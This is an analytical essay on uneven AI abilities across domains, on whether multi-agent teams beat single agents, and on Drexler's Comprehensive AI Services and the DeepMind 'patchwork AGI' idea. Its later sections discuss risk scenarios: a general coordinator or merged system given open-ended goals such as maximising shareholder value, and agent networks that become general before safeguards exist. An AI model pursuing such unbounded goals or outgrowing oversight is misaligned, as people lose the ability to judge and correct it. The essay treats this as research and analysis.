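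A single scale of ability is harder to defend when it has to cover people as well as models. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking can reproduce both patterns. A summer 2026 extension of Epoch's index therefore uses four scales and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a one-scale version did.

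| Scale | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Agentic tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because no leading model has taken them |

The best model scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, against 81.2% for experts. The top result is less impressive than it looks, because scores on such tests depend more on recall across a whole field than on the ability to do science. The positions on the other scales are uncertain, since only 6% of the possible scores exist. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different scales until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The position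 on puzzles may also have changed since the analysis, because the later model GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on most ARC-AGI-3 levels.

### Time horizons by domain

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, because 60% may be excellent on one and poor on another. The evaluation organisation METR instead uses human working time as a common unit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The human time is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

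The calculation again uses a logistic curve. For a task that takes a person time t, an agent with horizon h succeeds with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. An agent with a horizon of one hour would then complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. To reach 80% success, it would need tasks of about 12 minutes.

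METR developed the time-horizon measure for software and research tasks. Its 2025 paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extends the measure using nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of human times. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. For driving, it converted the distance Tesla's self-driving system covered between human takeovers into time.

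| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

A horizon of 100 minutes in programming corresponded to one of between one and two and a half minutes in computer use. Clumsy use of the mouse may explain much of this gap. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. But agents also did badly on the other test, WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page instead of looking at the screen. For videos, the horizon was not a useful measure because models did almost as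 well on long ones as on short ones.

Differences in growth may matter more than differences in level. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, a domain could cover that distance in a little over two years, which fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. At Tesla's rate, it would take 11 years. (Waymo's cars were probably far ahead of Tesla's, but Waymo hasn't published the necessary data.)

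Many of the human times were rough estimates. METR's Thomas Kwa, for example, timed himself on 28 of the competition mathematics problems. Such errors matter, but they are probably too small to explain the main gap. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's software data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, whereas the gap for computer use was a factor of at least 40. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

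A ratio between two time horizons is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same holds outside software, agents could have closed much of the computer-use gap quickly.

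A larger problem is the choice of domains. Most of these benchmarks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train for. METR notes that they mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The spread across all human work is probably wider than a factor of 100.

### Horizons in late 2026

In September 2026, METR's main page on time horizons still relied on the 2025 study for domains other than software, so nobody has an up-to-date set of horizons to compare. OpenAI's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that computer use has improved greatly, but we can't convert that score into a time horizon without knowing how long the tasks take humans.

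Time horizons on software tasks have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take them eight hours or more.

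METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

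OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own laboratory (*Research acceleration*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

The 46% figure implies a horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's research tasks, far below a working week. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is typical. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The METR-style horizons are extrapolated from the ECI, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but it is plausible that horizons are shorter on real work. METR says that its tasks are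 cleaner than most paid work, and that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

### "Jagged AGI"

Benchmarks can miss problems that an experienced user notices. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he asks whether it is an AGI, which he defines as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. His answer is "almost", or "Jagged AGI".

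One task was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. No public instructions seemed to exist, so Fable read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, then wrote six games that worked on the first attempt. Another task was to launch a business. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, using agendas from 201 city and county governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester, but stopped the experiment before Fable could try to run the business.

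The weaknesses appeared when Mollick asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first website was accurate but dull, and its next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable identified none of these problems itself, though each took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out. Mollick concludes that the remaining gaps are more about taste and judgment than simple errors, but admits that unclear instructions may have been partly to blame.

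This is one expert's impression of a few self-chosen tasks, with no human competitor and no blind grading, so it can't establish how Fable compares with experts in general. But it fits METR's results on designing tests. The expert also reported that Fable could repair its work quickly but needed someone else to see what was wrong, which a pass rate would not show.

### How models can rank alike and still be uneven

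A strong general factor is compatible with large gaps between domains, because it can't show whether a domain is hard for every model. In the invented table, all four models do badly at computer use, with scores from 4% to 16%. If each of those scores were 80 points higher, their average would also rise by 80 points. PCA first subtracts the average, so the correlations, the weights and the 78% would all stay the same.

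If typical people scored 50% in mathematics and coding and 75% in computer use, Model 4, which has the highest G, would also be the most uneven relative to people. It would score 40 points above them in mathematics and 63 points below them in computer use. Model 1 would score below people in all three domains. A rise in general ability can therefore make a system more uneven relative to people, at least for a while.

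The domain versions of the ECI have the same limitation. Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering show how its profile differs from a typical model's. If all models were far better at mathematics than at software engineering by human standards, these scores wouldn't show it. This is also a problem for proposals to limit AI progress using a single measure, because one score can't show where a system has passed human ability.

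The general factor is a reason to expect the next model to improve in most of the domains developers test. If the contingent explanation is right, this broad improvement will continue only while developers keep funding progress in each domain. Epoch AI also makes this point.

Horizons give a better idea of how much the remaining unevenness would matter. An agent might have a horizon of 100 minutes in programming and one minute in computer use. If both doubled every four months, they would reach about 1,700 hours and 17 hours after 40 months. The ratio would still be 100 to 1, but the agent could succeed about half the time at two-day tasks in its weaker domain. A one-minute horizon that doubled only every 20 months would grow to four minutes over the same period.

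## How specialised agents are combined

If an agent improves slowly in its weaker domains, its owner can give that part of the work to another agent. Agents that share a task form a multi-agent system, or team. Its members may be specialists, general models in narrow roles, or several copies of one model. Copies have the same strengths and weaknesses, so when a team of them beats a single agent, complementary skills can't be the reason. Often the team does better because it uses more computation.

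### How a team does a task

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 team of AI agents that answers research questions by searching the web. A lead agent reads the question, writes a plan and saves it, since the model loses text once its working memory passes 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then splits the question into parts and creates a sub-agent for each. The sub-agents search at the same time, each with its own working memory, and send back what they find. The lead agent decides whether the findings are enough, creates more sub-agents if they aren't, and writes the report. Another agent then adds citations that match the report's claims to their sources.

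The lead agent is an orchestrator, a program or model that splits a task, assigns the parts to agents and assembles the results. Splitting the task was hard. An early version gave brief instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Another early version created 50 sub-agents for a simple query. Anthropic's developers then had the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. They added rules about team size, from one agent to look up a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

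Assigning tasks was easy in this team because the sub-agents all ran the same model. An orchestrator of specialists also needs reliable information about what each one does well.

### Ways to organise a team

An orchestrator with sub-agents suits work that splits into separate parts. In a pipeline, each agent passes its result to the next. One agent might extract the facts from an insurance claim, a second compare them with the policy, and a third draft the reply. Developers can test each stage separately, but a mistake at the first stage will reach the customer unless a later agent notices it.

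In a group discussion, the agents answer separately, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. If each of n agents reads every other agent's answer, a round involves n(n − 1) messages. Four agents exchange 12 messages and eight exchange 56, so discussion soon takes a lot of computation as agents are added.

A market assigns work by bidding. An agent announces a task, other agents offer to do it and state a price or an estimated chance of success, and the first agent picks an offer. The computer scientist Reid Smith described one such scheme, the contract net protocol, in 1980. A market needs no central record of everyone's skills, but it works well only if the bidders judge their own abilities accurately. None of the experiments below tests a market.

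Agents from different developers also need a common format for finding and calling one another. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in 2024, connects agents to tools. An agent requests a list of tools from a server, receives a description of each and the inputs it needs, and calls the one it selects. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes a "card", a small file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can read the card, send a task and follow its progress until the result arrives.

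Neither protocol guarantees that a tool or agent does the tasks in its description well. Anthropic found that tool descriptions varied greatly in quality and that a bad one could lead an agent to take a completely wrong approach.

### Agents A and B as a team

Agents A and B, the uneven and the even one with the same 50% average, could also work together. Suppose a project needs coding, negotiation, web research and laboratory work, in that order, and fails if any step fails. A alone finishes it with probability

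0.95 × 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.10 ≈ 1.4%,

and B with probability 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. A team that uses A for coding and research and B for the rest reaches

0.95 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 17.8%.

The project now needs three handovers. If each succeeds with probability h, the team's chance of success is 0.178 × h³. This is 13.0% at h = 0.9, and if h is below about 0.71, the team does worse than B alone. The order of the steps also matters, because if both of A's steps came first, the project would need only one handover and the team's chance would be 16.0% at h = 0.9.

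These figures assume that every step and handover succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is seldom true of real projects. If B could do every step of half of all projects and no step of the other half, it would still succeed at 50% of each kind of work, but it would finish 50% of projects instead of 6.25%. Dependence can also lower the completion rate, for example when slightly faulty code goes unnoticed and makes the laboratory step harder.

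Now suppose a perfect check follows each step, and an agent that fails can try once more with the same chance of success. A step with success rate p then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

| Who does the work | One attempt per step | One retry allowed per step |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| B alone | 6.25% | 31.6% |
| Team, perfect handovers | 17.8% | 52.6% |
| Team, handovers at 0.9 | 13.0% | 38.3% |

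B with retries does much better than the team without them. Comparing a team that checks and retries with a lone B that doesn't would give 52.6% against 6.25%, but most of that gap would disappear if B could retry too. Many published comparisons have this problem.

### Teams and single agents with similar budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to compare single agents and teams on equal terms. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tests of agents' work, giving single agents and teams the same tools and prompts. They also capped the total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer than a lone agent did. The teams included orchestrators with sub-agents, group discussions, separate agents whose answers were joined by a program, and a hybrid of orchestrator and discussion.

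| Test | Single agent | Orchestrator team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (orchestrator) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (discussion) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (discussion) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (separate agents) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

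Averaged over all tests and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied very widely. Financial analysis was naturally suited to being divided among agents. One could read news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could study the effect on operations. A single agent worked through the same sources in sequence and covered less.

Each Minecraft task had a few steps that depended on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory. A third agent did the only necessary work, and much of the team's budget went on messages.

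Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. There was an exception in office tasks, where discussion still helped a little even though the single agent scored 62.9%. With only six tests, it is hard to separate the effect of the single agent's success rate from that of the type of work. The Minecraft tasks, for example, were both sequential and fairly easy for a single agent.

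The budgets were only roughly equal in practice. Orchestrator teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. The teams' failures are more convincing because they occurred despite the extra work, but the extra computation may also explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set a stricter limit by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same maximum number of "thinking" tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required several facts in a chain, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, a pipeline 37.9% and a debate 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the debate almost caught up, at 42.0% against the single agent's 42.6%. Teams were ahead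 at 100 tokens, but that is too few for a model to reason usefully.

Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that pass between the members of a team. If the messages depend only on C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a document for a colleague can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A single agent that used C perfectly would therefore do at least as well as any team that relied on the messages.

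Real models don't use long or confusing material perfectly, so a team can sometimes do better than a single agent. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the material with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the pipeline clearly beat it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a team whose members have different skills or private information, because their messages then depend on more than C.

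### How teams go wrong

Pipelines sometimes lose a correct answer in a handover between agents. In Tran and Kiela's tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the pipeline got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer.

A wider study examined five open-source team frameworks on 150 tasks. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), human annotators identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design or unclear roles, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking or stopping at the wrong time. Clearer roles and better orchestration helped but weren't enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the study's dataset grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs, and that its researchers doubted better models alone would solve the problem, since capable people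 also fail in badly designed organisations.

Checking reduces some errors but introduces others. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, single agents left out necessary earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. An orchestrator reduced this to 8.3% but introduced coordination failures, such as conflicting assignments, in 1.8%. The hybrid teams, which had more channels of communication, had coordination failures in 12.4%.

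Teams can also become too large. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares them to networks of computers, in which machines make conflicting changes or wait for the slowest one. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and worse with more. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, although this doesn't show that the applications were good.

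### More computation or complementary skills?

Anthropic reports that a team of AI research agents, with Claude Opus 4 directing sub-agents that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

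The sub-agents added capacity but had no special expertise that Opus 4 lacked. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. The extra tokens can still be worth paying for, since a single agent may run out of working memory long before it runs out of budget.

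A simple way to use more computing power with one model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) used this method to test nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single attempt by one agent, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also make repeated attempts.

One of the nine studies shows how this happens. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and tests, a single attempt scored 67.0%, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a vote over the five agents' first answers, before they had read anything from one another, scored 74.7%. The debate did better than a single attempt but worse than the vote, which required less computation.

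The true cost of a debate is easy to underestimate. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the share of tokens in a single attempt that the reply takes up, as opposed to the question. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 20. A fair opponent for that debate is therefore a vote over 20 answers from one model, and a vote over five is a generous concession to the debaters.

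Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of why discussion can hurt. Suppose that each round corrects a wrong agent with probability c and misleads a correct one with probability s. If the agents' accuracy is p, a round changes it by

(1 − p) × c − p × s,

which is negative whenever p is above c/(c + s). With c = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the threshold is 67%. Agents that start at 50% rise to 55% after one round, but agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. Real values of c and s will vary with the question and the number of agents who agree, but the model offers one reason why teams would help less as their members improve.

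### Experiments with mixed teams

Teams of different models are a closer test of complementary skills. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined three small models from different developers and gave the agents different personas, such as a mathematician or a careful logician. Two such agents scored 67.7% by voting, slightly above the 65.3% for 16 identical agents.

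They argue that identical agents mostly repeat one another. In their model, K independent lines of reasoning recover at least 1 − e^(−αK) of the missing information about the answer, where α reflects how often a new line adds something useful. On a set of school science questions, they estimated K at 1.20 for identical agents and 1.52 for the most varied teams. If α were 0.5, these teams would recover at least 45% and 53% of the missing information, respectively. Voting accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%.

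But the 65.3% is an average over teams built from each of the three models. A team built only from the best model would have scored higher, so some of the gain may come from adding a stronger model. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in a small test of 13 mixed teams on web browsing. With an orchestrator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model. In discussions, mixed teams gained 2.0 points, largely because of the stronger member.

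*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with their best member. Four different models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. These are the percentages of correct answers, with 100 questions per test.

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team with a hint | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
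| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Without a hint about which model had the most expertise on a question, the team scored below its best member on every test, though only the loss in mathematics was large. With the hint, the team beat the best single model on four tests. But the researchers chose the expert by checking which models had answered correctly, which is possible only when the answer is already known.

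The last column suggests how much a perfect orchestrator could gain by always choosing the right model. It probably exaggerates the value of complementary skills, because four attempts by one model would also raise the chance of at least one right answer.

Agents may not follow an expert's advice even when they know who the expert is. In another of the team's experiments, agents ranked equipment for surviving on the Moon, and one agent had expert information about every item. It explained that a portable heater was of little use because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more made larger errors, and so did larger teams. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable contributes to this, but they didn't test it.

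An agent may also hold information that the others lack. Suppose three agents each see one coin and must say whether the total number of heads is odd or even. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty. Giving one agent extra attempts wouldn't help. However, models don't always pool such information successfully. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for multiple-choice questions among the members of a debate, the team scored below random guessing.

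None of these experiments combined agents trained for different domains, so they are weak evidence about teams of true specialists. Complementary skills help most clearly when the members are different kinds of system. For example, a language model that gets its chess moves from Stockfish gains far more than it could from a vote among copies of itself. The handover is also about as reliable as possible, because a chess position has an exact notation and Stockfish returns a legal move. A negotiating agent has no equally precise way to brief a laboratory agent.

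## Whether general capability could emerge from a network of specialists

If enough specialists could find one another and pass work along, the network might handle almost any task people can do, even though each member could do only a few. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected developers to build up a complete range of AI services, which could make AI general in this way. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think such a network could form without anyone planning it.

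### Comprehensive AI Services

K. Eric Drexler looked at advanced AI in terms of what it does for its users. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. "Comprehensive AI Services", or CAIS, is his name for a collection of services that grows until it covers nearly every task, including developing new services. He was arguing against a picture, common at the time, of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more intelligent.

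The ability to develop new services would make the collection general. Some requests will always fall outside what the existing services do. Development services would then interpret the request, suggest a design, get clarification from the client, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. On this view, breadth depends less on what the services can do today than on how quickly they can produce a missing one. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly judge a system by how fast it learns.

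Drexler expects this because, if AI can gradually speed up every human task, it can also speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. By 2017 programs were already searching for better network designs and training methods, within limits that people set. AI could therefore keep improving through better development tools, without any agent having to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks self-modifying agents would be harder to build and would add little once the services existed. Developers would still make agents, but as one product among many.

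This argument supports the automation of research better than it supports services, because a single general agent could automate research too. The case for services depends more on their engineering advantages. A translation system doesn't need to contain the tools for building AI, and developers can test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it. They can also pool experience. A self-driving car company can learn from millions of miles of driving a day across its fleet and then update every car.

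Drexler also expected services to be easier to manage. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would be trained to use that knowledge only for translation. A collection of services would also not necessarily behave like one agent with one goal, because some services could compete with others or criticise their work. Drexler thought the problem of what advanced AI might choose to do was fairly tractable, but he still saw ample risks, including that people would misuse it.

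### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, responded to Drexler's idea in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agrees that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single AI outperforms people at nearly everything. But he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

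One difficulty is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Ngo doesn't object to all modules, but he doubts that modules with roles people can understand would compete with structures that a system learns for itself. The best reply is that a service can be as large as its task requires, so essay writing could be a single service with very broad knowledge, like translation. This answers the objection, but it makes the service more powerful and so harder to make safe.

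Ngo also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it should be more efficient to build one system with all of them that picks up new tasks quickly. A defender of CAIS can answer that companies could share the expensive part across services and still deploy it in narrow roles. Developers have since done roughly that, although sharing makes the services much less separate than they first appeared.

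Another objection is that if a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Its owners might join the services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In his own report, Drexler answers that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. That seems right while people can still judge the advice they receive, but much less certain once they can't.

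Finally, something has to combine the services when a new task arrives. Ngo argues that this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans, which would make it much like the agent that CAIS was supposed to avoid. He guesses that Drexler would also build the coordinator out of bounded services, in which case they disagree about whether it could compete with a unified one. Current practice gives both some support. The orchestrator in Anthropic's multi-agent research system is a single general model, as Ngo would expect, but its job ends when it has answered the question, which fits Drexler's idea of a bounded service.

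### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report appeared shortly before OpenAI's GPT-2. Since then, developers have come to rely on foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, says the report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that companies would instead train a separate model for each task, and that automation would spread gradually from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive.

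Barnett uses an example with invented figures to show why foundation models change this. Automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a company can build a general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion from scratch and only $1.009 trillion with the general model. Automation could therefore go quickly from almost nothing to almost everything. Barnett expects some specialisation to survive because smaller, adapted models are cheaper to run, but thinks only a few companies will have the money to build the best base models.

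Barnett and commenters on his post disagree at length about whether Drexler was right to expect many AIs instead of one. One commenter argues that copies of GPT-4 have nearly the same values and memories, which makes them closer to a single large agent than a reader of Drexler would have expected. Barnett replies that the copies weren't coordinating to achieve anything, and that each provided a bounded service. Another commenter remembers Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem on one floor of DeepMind's building. If that memory is accurate, CAIS was never a forecast of how many companies would be involved.

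Drexler reassessed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought his abstract model fitted the facts quite well, though the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology was now translating, writing code and answering medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to specialise. He accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a unified general system would be needlessly complex. He now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that they were likely to be developed.

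Drexler's later essays put more weight on how models work together. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration is now central. *Orchestrating Intelligence* adds that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role, since a general model often directs others.

As of late 2026, Drexler looks right about the growing automation of AI research and the value of giving AI bounded tasks. He was wrong about the components, which are mostly a few general models in different roles. The revised forecast is also harder to test, because if a general model in a narrow role counts as a service, almost any use of AI will seem to confirm it. Barnett similarly complains that Drexler made few predictions precise enough to score.

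### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. A patchwork AGI would be a network of agents that meets this standard collectively, although no single agent in it does. The researchers cite Drexler as a forerunner, but they are mainly concerned about a network that becomes general without anyone intending it, because people who deliberately build a modular AGI can add safeguards as they go.

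The hypothesis begins with agents that have complementary strengths. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models had time horizons under three hours on software tasks. The best can now complete tasks about a working week long, but their abilities remain uneven.

Scaffolds can add to the differences, so two agents that run the same model can have different strengths. For example, a scaffold for legal work might contain legal knowledge and make the agent follow a lawyer's sequence of steps, which would help with contracts but hinder most other work.

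Cost is another reason to expect variety. The leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to continue even if leading models become much cheaper, because a custom model may still cost slightly less. But the cheaper model is often a small general one, so cost is a better reason to expect a network of many models than a network of specialists.

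The agents then need a way to find and use one another, which common protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent provide. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents. Protocols can also reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, briefing, checking and paying another agent.

To see why those costs matter, suppose a job is worth $10 and needs k skills, each held by a different agent that charges $1. The job needs k − 1 handovers, so if each handover costs t dollars, the whole job costs k + (k − 1)t dollars. The table gives the largest number of skills the job can combine without losing money.

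| Cost of each handover | Skills a $10 job can combine |
|---|---|
| $5.00 | 2 |
| $2.00 | 4 |
| $0.50 | 7 |
| Nothing | 10 |

Tomašev and colleagues don't assume that the costs will fall quickly. With electricity and information technology, companies had to reorganise before they saw much benefit, and measured productivity dipped before it rose. But if standards made handovers almost free, the network could become complex faster than anyone built safety measures for it.

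The change could also come suddenly, from a better orchestrator. Suppose a job needs ten agents and nine handovers, each agent does its part perfectly, and each handover independently succeeds 80% of the time. The job will succeed with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. If a better orchestrator raised the success rate of each handover to 95%, the job would succeed 63% of the time, with no change to the agents. Changes to scaffolds have already produced sudden gains of this kind in single models. Tomašev and colleagues add that a network might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could borrow skills from one another or buy them in a market.

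### A financial report by four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary. Tomašev and colleagues say the network is capable of financial analysis, which none of the four agents can do alone.

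The example shows division of labour in a single domain. A car factory also makes something that none of its workers could make alone, but nobody would call the factory generally intelligent. And the four agents seem to differ mainly in their tools. If agent A could search the web, read documents and run code, it might write the whole report, though probably less well than a team would.

Generality depends on how many kinds of task the network can handle in total. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and two agents can each do 40 of them, with 10 in common. Sending each task to the right agent would then cover 70 kinds. If the agents can do five more only by working together, the pair can handle 75. The financial report is an example of a task that needs collaboration, but it doesn't show how many kinds of task the network could handle in total.

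### Recognising a patchwork AGI

Developers can test a single model before they release it, but there may be no clear moment when a network becomes generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a patchwork AGI exists when a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to meet some threshold for general intelligence. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can do, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also look for "intelligence cores", which are stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. If the change is gradual, trends in these measures may be more informative than any threshold.

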